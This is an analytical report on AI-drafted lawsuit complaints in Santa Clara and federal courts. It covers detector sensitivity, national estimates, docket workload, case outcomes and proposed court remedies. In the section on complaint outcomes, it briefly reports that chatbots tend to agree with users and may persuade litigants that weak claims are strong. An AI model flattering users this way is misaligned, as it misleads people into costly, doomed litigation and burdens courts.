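Focal News reports that 72% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, compared with about a third of attorneys' complaints. The number of AI-assisted complaints from each group also depends on how many complaints each group files. The published rates give a rough idea of that. If s is the fraction of complaints that self-represented people file, then:

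**overall share = s × 72% + (1 − s) × 33%**

If the overall share is 35%, self-represented people file about 4% of the complaints, rising to about 17% if the overall share is 40%. These estimates are sensitive to rounding. If "about a third" for attorneys is really 30%, the second estimate becomes 24%. Still, self-represented people probably file less than a quarter of the county's non-debt complaints.

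Suppose self-represented people file 100 of every 1,000 complaints. At the reported rates, 72 of their complaints would be AI-assisted, along with about 300 of the 900 filed by lawyers, so lawyers would account for about four-fifths of the AI-assisted complaints. Self-represented people would have to file at least 32% of all complaints to account for most of the AI-assisted ones. The overall AI-assisted share would then be about 46%, which the researchers would be unlikely to have described as "more than a third".

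KQED's headline says that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers." Complaints filed without a lawyer are more likely to be AI-assisted, but most of the AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara probably come from law firms. Stanford's one-third figure therefore mostly measures how lawyers draft complaints, many of which they would presumably have filed anyway. Shah and Levy's paper is mainly about people without lawyers, because they account for most of the growth in federal lawsuits.

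### The difference in lawyers' rates

The gap between the state and federal figures is too large for the mix of filers to explain. Self-represented people are underrepresented in the archive that Shah and Levy used, which probably lowered the federal share. But even if lawyers had written every complaint in the federal sample, the share would be about 33% at Santa Clara's rate for lawyers. It was 18%, with a 95% interval that reaches only about 24%. So either federal lawyers use AI less than Santa Clara lawyers do, or Pangram missed more of their AI text.

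Easier entry to state courts doesn't explain the gap either. It would raise the state figure mainly by bringing in more plaintiffs without lawyers, who use AI more. But these plaintiffs probably file less than a quarter of Santa Clara's non-debt complaints, and they are about as common in federal court. According to *The New Pro Se*, they filed 22.3% of non-prisoner federal suits in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

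Court rules might make federal lawyers more cautious about using AI. Shah and Levy say that most federal district courts now require attorneys to certify whether they used AI in a filing, although it is hard to tell how much this affects lawyers' behavior. A lawyer who has to disclose AI use may avoid it, or may rewrite a chatbot's draft enough that a detector no longer recognizes it.

### How much AI text Pangram may have missed

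The table below uses the correction formula to show how much the gap could narrow once missed AI text is counted. It assumes a false positive rate of one in 800, the rate in the older federal complaints. The middle column uses the 18% flagged share, and the outer columns use the ends of its 95% interval.

| Pangram's sensitivity | Prevalence if 13.3% flagged | Prevalence if 18.0% flagged | Prevalence if 23.9% flagged |
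|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| 70% | 19% | 26% | 34% |
| 50% | 26% | 36% | 48% |

If sensitivity were about 54%, the federal prevalence would be one-third, so missed text could explain all of the gap. At the top of the sampling interval, a sensitivity of 71% would be enough to explain the gap.

Pangram's true sensitivity on these complaints is unknown, and the evidence is mixed. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram's near-perfect accuracy on general text largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text run through a "humanizer." But a complaint that a lawyer has reworked is a harder test than a passage straight from an AI model.

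Stanford's results suggest that a detector can miss many AI-assisted complaints. According to Stanford HAI, a detector at one setting flagged only 10% of the 2026 complaints from Santa Clara. If a third of those complaints were AI-assisted, the detector caught at most 30% of the AI-assisted ones. A sensitivity of 50% is therefore plausible for the federal test, though the 10% result may come from a different detector or an unusually strict setting.

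Detectors can miss most AI text in other specialized writing too. Huang and colleagues found that EditLens caught only 24.5% of the AI-written prose in mathematical papers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Some of the error could also be in the Stanford estimate. If a fifth of the known AI filings used for calibration contained mostly human prose, an estimate of one-third would mean a true prevalence of about 27%. The federal prevalence would also be about 27% if Pangram detected only two-thirds of AI filings. Two moderate errors could therefore explain the gap as easily as one large one.

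Researchers could test this by running Pangram on the Santa Clara complaints with Shah and Levy's rule, which counts any positive probability of AI as a flag. If Pangram flagged about 18% of them, the difference in method would explain the gap. If it flagged a third, the gap would have to come from differences in the complaints themselves.

### Timing, case types and location

Timing could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The federal complaints are from the first months of 2026, while Stanford's may cover a longer part of the year. The federal flagged share rose from an average of 10.5% in 2025 to 18% in early 2026. The midpoints of those periods are about seven months apart, so the share rose by roughly one percentage point a month. If Stanford's complaints run from January to September, their midpoint is about three months later than the federal sample's. At the same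 pace, the federal share would have reached about 21% by then.

The two samples also contain different kinds of cases. The Stanford study excluded debt collection suits, with their templated complaints. Shah and Levy describe filters that remove prisoners' cases from their sample of complaints, but not the near-identical complaints filed in mass litigation. Their sample can also include suits that ask a judge to review an earlier decision, such as a refusal of disability benefits. Plaintiffs in these suits point to errors in an existing record and have less of a story to tell, so a chatbot may be less useful to them.

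Shah and Levy's breakdown of case types implies that such reviews made up about 18% of federal suits before ChatGPT. If the 2026 sample had the same proportion and none of the reviews contained AI text, leaving them out would raise the flagged share from 18% to 22%. Template-like complaints could explain the whole gap only if they made up nearly half of the sample and contained no AI text.

There is little evidence that early adoption of AI in the Bay Area explains the difference. In *The New Pro Se*, the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had the lowest share of complaints with AI-like prose. That measure covers only self-represented plaintiffs, though, so lawyers in Silicon Valley could still be well ahead of lawyers elsewhere in adopting AI.

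Researchers could test this in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which serves both Santa Clara and San Francisco. They could apply the same method to complaints there and in the two county courts, so that they compare federal and state complaints from the same area, often by the same lawyers. Comparing the federal complaints with those in other districts would then show whether the Bay Area is unusual.

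Several small differences could together explain the whole gap. Adjusting the 18% for timing gives about 21%, and removing review cases raises it to about 26%. If Pangram caught 80% of the AI-assisted complaints, the share among the remaining cases would be about 32%. These adjustments rest on guesses, so they don't establish how much each factor contributes, but they do show that the two results are compatible with AI-assisted text being about equally common in state and federal complaints.

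### Scaling the shares to the country

The federal share is easier to scale up to a national total because the sample comes from across the country. The 41,490 self-represented suits in fiscal 2025 were 16.8% of all federal suits, which implies a total of about 247,000. At the early 2026 rate, Pangram would flag about 44,000 complaints a year, or between 33,000 and 59,000 allowing for sampling error. The true number of AI-assisted complaints could be considerably higher if Pangram misses many.

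Even the total number of state lawsuits is uncertain. Law360 cites the NCSC's count of 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, while Stanford University (2026) gives 20 million a year. The larger figure may include family cases, which the NCSC usually counts separately.

Debt collection makes up as much as two-fifths of state civil cases, so only about 7.5 million of the 12.5 million cases in 2023 may have been other kinds of suits. If a third of those had AI-assisted complaints, as in Santa Clara, the national total would be 2.5 million. At half that rate, it would be 1.25 million. If there were instead 20 million cases, including 4.7 million debt suits, a rate of one-third for the rest would give 5.1 million. The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, and all three assume that debt collectors' complaints contain no AI text.

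They also assume that the other cases resemble those in Santa Clara. In Oregon's circuit courts, debt suits made up 52% of the civil docket in 2022, and evictions made up about 18%. Landlords who evict many tenants probably reuse their paperwork, as debt collectors do. If a third of the remaining complaints were AI-assisted and none of the debt or eviction complaints were, the share for the whole docket would be only about 10%.

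Court forms could lower the national share further. In Cohen-Sasson's federal data, AI-like prose rose less than a third as much in complaints on standard forms as in those written without a form. Small claims plaintiffs usually fill in a form, so a state with many small claims cases is likely to have less AI text per complaint than one where people have to write their own.

Results from the other two courts in Stanford's study would give some idea of how unusual the Bay Area is. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and the study's four courts, which the researchers did not choose at random, can't represent them all. A national estimate would need a sample of courts from different regions, with each kind of case weighted by its share of the national total.

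Stanford University estimates that 75% of state civil cases involve someone without a lawyer. Santa Clara's 72% rate shouldn't be applied to those cases, because the person without a lawyer is often the defendant, who doesn't write the complaint.

Combining the state and federal shares would add little, because the national share depends almost entirely on the state share, which nobody has measured outside a few counties. The 247,000 federal suits are only about one in fifty of the country's civil suits. Weighted by number of cases, a federal share of 18% would add less than half a percentage point to the national figure, and even if every federal complaint were AI-assisted, the federal courts would add only about 2 points.

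### Whether AI has a larger effect on state courts

Shah and Levy predict that AI's effect is "likely larger still" in state and local courts, because those courts are easier to use. If "larger" refers to the number of additional lawsuits, they are probably right. Self-represented suits in federal court were 18,280 above their old average in fiscal 2025. State courts would match that increase if AI raised their 12.5 million civil cases by 0.15%.

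The prediction is less certain if it refers to the percentage increase. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) sets out a simple model of the choice between hiring a lawyer, suing without one and not suing. The researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. In their model, AI reduces the effort of drafting, and they note that this reduction matters less in "short-form proceedings."

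Suppose a person's claim is worth v, and her chance of winning without a lawyer is π. Drafting the complaint takes effort worth d, and AI removes a fraction a of that effort. Zhang and colleagues leave out court fees, but adding a fee f is straightforward. If she isn't going to hire a lawyer, suing is worthwhile when her expected gain is at least as large as her costs:

**π × v ≥ f + (1 − a) × d**

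The smallest claim worth bringing is therefore (f + (1 − a) × d) / π. AI lowers this minimum by a × d / π, an amount that doesn't depend on the fee.

As an invented example, suppose a plaintiff has a one in four chance of winning and AI halves the drafting work. If a federal complaint takes $1,000 of effort and costs $405 to file, AI lowers the smallest claim worth filing from $5,620 to $3,620. If a state court form takes $100 of effort and costs $200 to file, the minimum falls only from $1,200 to $1,000. The state court is much easier to use in this example, but AI makes a narrower range of additional claims worth filing there.

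The number of additional lawsuits also depends on how many people have claims within the affected range. State courts handle many small disputes, so even a narrow range could include a lot of people. Some state complaints, such as those in employment or complex business cases, take as much work as federal ones. Shah and Levy's prediction is more plausible for these state cases than for small claims, where a plaintiff may need to write only a few lines.

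Stanford's data can't show whether AI has increased the number of lawsuits, because they measure only the text of complaints. Dan Ho told Focal News that many self-represented litigants use generative AI in place of internet searches or library visits, so some of the people behind the 72% would have sued without AI a few years ago.

The data allow a rough upper limit on how many lawsuits self-represented people could have added by using AI to draft complaints. If these people file 10% of Santa Clara's non-debt complaints, and 72% of those are AI-assisted, the AI-assisted ones make up 7.2% of all non-debt complaints. Even if none of them would have been filed without AI, they would have increased non-debt filings by only about 8%. The 18,280 extra suits in federal court also increased the total there by about 8%.

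With a self-represented share of 20%, the limit for Santa Clara would be about 17%. These limits leave out people who got advice from a chatbot but wrote their own complaints, and people who hired a lawyer after a chatbot told them they had a case. Santa Clara could therefore have seen a larger percentage increase than the federal courts, but its high rate of AI use doesn't show that it did. A much better test would be yearly counts of Santa Clara plaintiffs without lawyers, from before 2022 onward and excluding debt cases.

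National spending on lawyers offers a little indirect evidence against a mass switch from lawyers to chatbots in state courts. Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services, after inflation, has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. State courts handle most litigation, so such a switch might have reduced that spending. But households also pay lawyers for wills and house purchases, and higher fees could have offset a fall in the number of clients.

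The growth in state filings is weak evidence for the prediction. Law360 suggested that generative AI might have caused the rise in contract cases in 2022 and 2023, because injury and real estate cases were not rising and nothing in the economy seemed to explain the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the NCSC, told Law360 that court administrators don't know whether AI is leading to more cases.

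AI is unlikely to have caused much of the 2023 increase. State courts received 1.2 million more civil cases that year than in 2022. For AI to account for the whole increase, nearly a tenth of state complaints would have had to be written with AI in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged only 1% of federal complaints from 2023. Debt collectors, who file many of the contract cases, more likely account for most of the rise.

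## What the evidence says about court workload and case outcomes

A court's workload can grow because more cases arrive, each case involves more activity, or cases take longer to finish. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a court could receive twice as many lawsuits but do little extra work if judges could dismiss most of the new ones after a quick read.

Nearly all the evidence on workload comes from federal courts. The Stanford study analyzed the text of state complaints. It did not measure how many motions followed, how long the cases lasted or who won. Stanford HAI writes that a wave of AI-generated cases "could overwhelm courts", but the study did not test this. ScoreMix estimates the share of complaints that are AI-assisted without identifying which ones, so the team couldn't simply look up how those cases turned out.

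### Measuring cases that are still open

Shah and Levy measured activity by counting docket entries, each of which records one event in a case, such as a motion, a response, an order or a hearing notice. They matched 46 million entries from PACER to the Federal Judicial Center's case records. Only 54 of the 94 district courts publish a complete feed of their entries, but those courts handle about 80% of non-prisoner self-represented cases.

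Many recent cases are still open, which can distort comparisons with older ones. Shah and Levy give an example in which half of all cases last 6 months, half last 18, and the data end on 31 December 2025. Cases filed long ago lasted 12 months on average. Among cases filed in early 2025, only the 6-month ones have finished, so the average for finished cases is 6 months. A researcher who ignored the open cases would wrongly conclude that courts now work twice as fast.

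To correct for this, Shah and Levy give every case the same amount of time. They choose a window of W days, drop cases filed less than W days before the data end, and ignore whatever happens after day W in the rest. For any day t within the window:

**share resolved by day t = (cases at least W days old that ended by day t) / (all cases at least W days old)**

With a six-month window, half of both the old and the new cases in the example have ended. A longer window captures slower cases but excludes more of the recent ones, where AI should have had the most effect. The main results use a 180-day window.

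### More cases, and more entries in each

From ChatGPT's release through the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced on average 64% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before the release. In the second quarter of 2025, the last with a full 180 days of data, the increase was 158%. The average is much lower because most of the growth came in 2025.

Neither figure measures the growth in lawsuits, though press reports can give that impression. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (MIT Technology Review), Kim (2026) writes that "the number of filings made more than doubled". That is roughly right for docket entries, but readers could easily take "filings" to mean new suits, which were only 79% above their old average in fiscal 2025. 404 Media describes the cases as containing more motions, but the count also includes judges' orders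 and routine notices.

The increase in entries per court combines two changes:

**entries per court = cases per court × entries per case**

Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Total entries rose 158%, to 2.58 times their old level, so the number of cases must have risen about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). More cases alone would have raised total entries by 87%, and more entries per case alone would have raised them by 38%. The remaining 33 percentage points arise because the added cases also have more entries.

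| Type of case | Entries per case before ChatGPT | Entries per case, second quarter of 2025 | Change per case | Change per court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-represented | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% | +158% |
| Self-represented, "simple" types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% | +179% |
| Self-represented, "complex" types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% | +82% |
| Both sides have lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% | – |

Shah and Levy suggest that AI made drafting easier for lawyers too, which would explain why docket entries also rose in cases with lawyers. Entries per case hardly changed in complex self-represented cases, which suggests that the rise didn't come from a change in how clerks record events. Such a change could raise the count without any extra work, but it should have affected those cases too.

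The table also implies that the number of self-represented cases per court grew by about 88% in simple case types and 80% in complex ones. That gap is much smaller than the gap in the self-represented share of cases. Immigration suits like those in Vermont, which the paper classes as complex, may account for some of the growth in complex cases.

Cases with lawyers probably added more entries overall than self-represented cases, because there are about five times as many. If the per-case figures held nationwide for a full year, self-represented cases would have added about 570,000 entries and represented cases about 1.1 million. Total entries would have risen by about 43%, and the self-represented share would have risen from 10% to 17%. This estimate is rough, but it supports Georgetown Law's complaint that the paper treats people without lawyers as the source of the strain on courts.

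The number of docket entries is also a poor measure of court workload, because a clerk can post a hearing notice in a minute, while a contested motion may take a judge days. Cases with self-represented litigants can take more work per entry, because judges have to screen weak complaints, interpret unclear ones and explain procedures that a lawyer would know.

Some entries do little to resolve the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes the case of Brownfield, an Oklahoma substitute teacher and wrestling coach suing over his removal from those jobs. After an AI hallucination in his case, a magistrate judge fined him $500, and he asked a district judge to cancel the fine. Two judges have therefore had to deal with an issue that does not help decide his claim.

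### How long cases last

The available data don't show self-represented cases taking longer to finish. The share that ended within 180 days dipped during the pandemic, then recovered and has stayed within its 2015–2019 range. Results for 90 and 365 days are similar. But the 365-day window excludes every case filed in 2025, when most of the growth in docket activity occurred, so a slowdown in longer cases wouldn't be visible yet.

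Even if durations stay the same, judges can have many more cases open at once. Once arrivals settle at a steady rate:

**open cases = new cases per month × average months open**

A court that receives 10 self-represented cases a month, each open for a year on average, has 120 open at any time. If arrivals rise by 87% and the average duration doesn't change, it will eventually have about 224.

So far, courts have kept pace by closing more cases. The number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000 for cases filed in the second quarter of 2025. Shah and Levy infer that the extra activity has not yet congested the courts enough to delay cases. But quick dismissals of weak new cases could be hiding delays in others.

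### How cases end

The table shows how self-represented cases ended if they finished within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | about 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy see little sign in the outcomes that easier drafting has attracted weaker cases. The additional cases could still be somewhat weaker. If they made up a third of recent cases, and judges dismissed 69% of them and 60% of the rest (the old rate), that would produce the recent overall dismissal rate of 63%.

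Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement in the same figures, with fewer losses and more settlements. It doesn't mention that dismissals rose by half as much as losses fell. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%.

Even that small improvement may come from a change in who lacks a lawyer. The share of self-represented cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% to 9% in fiscal 2025. Self-represented plaintiffs who fail often have their cases dismissed, while defendants who lose have judgments entered against them. A smaller share of such defendants would reduce the share of recorded losses even if nobody did better in court.

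Based on the paper's counts, only about a third of self-represented cases appear to end within 180 days. Trials and many contested rulings come later, so the table provides little evidence about whether AI helps people win.

### Outcomes of complaints with AI-like prose

Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT's release, whether or not anyone used AI. *The New Pro Se* compares recent complaints with each other, using Cohen-Sasson's measure of AI-like prose. Its main comparison is between 406 complaints flagged as AI-like and 1,911 that were not, all of them free-form complaints in finished civil rights and "other statutory" cases.

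Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, not counting settlements or voluntary withdrawals. Of the flagged cases, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered the complaint, compared with 39.0% of the others.

There was no sign that complaints flagged as AI-like won more often than others. Among cases with a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the rest. But 6.4% is only three wins in 47 cases, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 17%. The sample is too small to rule out that flagged complaints win twice as often as the others, or far less often.

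The flagged complaints look more like legal documents, with a median of 6.0 citations to cases, statutes or regulations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Cohen-Sasson calls the combination of more polished complaints and worse results a "litigation-efficacy paradox" and suggests several explanations. Federal judges look for facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot may be better at producing citations than at drawing those facts out of a litigant. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may convince people that a weak claim is strong. Inexperience could also contribute, since flagged complaints came more often from first-time filers.

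The gap in dismissals could also arise because *The New Pro Se* leaves out cases that are still open and, unlike Shah and Levy's paper, doesn't follow each case for the same length of time. AI-like complaints became more common over the period, so they are newer on average, and a smaller share of the slow ones has finished.

In an invented example, judges dismiss half of all complaints after 6 months and the other half settle after 18, regardless of AI use. If 80% of unflagged complaints and 60% of flagged ones are more than 18 months old, and the rest are between 6 and 18 months old, the dismissal rate among finished cases would be 56% for unflagged complaints and 63% for flagged ones. That gap is about as large as the real one, even though the complaints in the example don't differ in quality. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem and proposes repeating the analysis when more cases have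 ended. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, each followed for a year, would largely solve it.

The two studies are compatible even if the gap in dismissal rates is real. Flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If judges dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often and treated the rest as before, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 1.3 points. Shah and Levy found a rise of about 3 points across all self-represented cases, and they reasonably describe this as little change.

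When more people sue, the number of successful cases can rise even if the success rate stays the same. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard can matter to people even when they lose.

### Whether AI makes filings better

AI detectors can't measure the quality of a legal document. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford HAI policy fellow, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality." A chatbot can write a clear complaint for a good claim or a hopeless one. If AI helps people draft documents but not win, Pfefferkorn said, they will have to adjust their expectations of it. Shah and Levy plan to assess complaints more directly, including how well the complaints respond to the relevant statutes and how often they contain invented citations.

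Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. But he also worries about arguments that cite real cases and still "shouldn't be relied upon." These could take courts more time to check than invented cases, because a clerk can detect an invented case by searching for it but has to read a real one to see whether it supports the argument.

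Some judges say AI makes their work easier. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she sees "better-drafted pleadings" from people without lawyers. She gets through their AI-drafted motions faster than the ones they write themselves, although she has to watch for invented material. Litigants who have rehearsed with a chatbot also answer her questions more confidently. If her experience is typical, judges' work has grown less than the number of docket entries, since each document takes less time to understand.

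Other judges have had worse experiences. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a store and demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard had to explain why ChatGPT was wrong before she could suggest a lower amount. According to TechSpot, Schiltz, the chief judge of Minnesota's federal district court, ordered that further filings, presumably from one litigant, would be "shredded without any additional notice." ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" but also acknowledge that AI could widen access to justice. The unchanged case durations do not yet support calling the trend an existential threat, but they are consistent with judges working harder to keep up.

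### Proposed remedies

Shah and Levy argue that demand for judges' time is rising while the supply is almost fixed. Congress sets the number of federal judges and last expanded it comprehensively in 1990. Interim guidance from the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy warn that because each side can produce documents more cheaply, litigants could enter an "arms race" that takes up more of judges' time without resolving more disputes.

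It also warns that federal agencies could face more AI-drafted suits than they can answer, and reports that the largest increases were in areas including immigration and benefits appeals. The Vermont suits are consistent with that concern. But *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases nationwide, so the threat to agencies may be narrower than the warning suggests.

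Shah and Levy propose, among other remedies, relaxing the limits on judges' use of AI. Courts can already use it for some tasks, because the ban Shah and Levy describe covers drafting opinions. Braswell uses AI to vet court documents, and Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that state judges are experimenting with it to manage their caseloads.

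Their other proposal is to send simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or a special triage process, and perhaps eventually to a new court that handles the simplest ones mostly with AI. The paper's categories would be a bad guide to which cases to send, because they are based on how common self-representation was. Voting rights, racketeering and antitrust suits are classed as simple, though some of these are among the hardest cases a federal judge hears. Triage would require examining individual complaints, which also takes time.

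Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training, triage procedures, rules for AI-assisted filings and careful testing of courts' own AI tools. He opposes banning self-represented people from using AI, because a ban would be hard for courts to enforce and could stop some people from getting remedies they are entitled to.

There is some experimental evidence that AI can help courts with routine checks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases that plaintiffs had won in the Los Angeles court because the defendant never responded. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the plaintiff should not have won, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. When reviewers used an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents, they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to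 34% less time. The largest gains were on requirements that involve searching through many documents. Judging whether a self-represented plaintiff has a plausible claim is less mechanical, so the savings there could be smaller.
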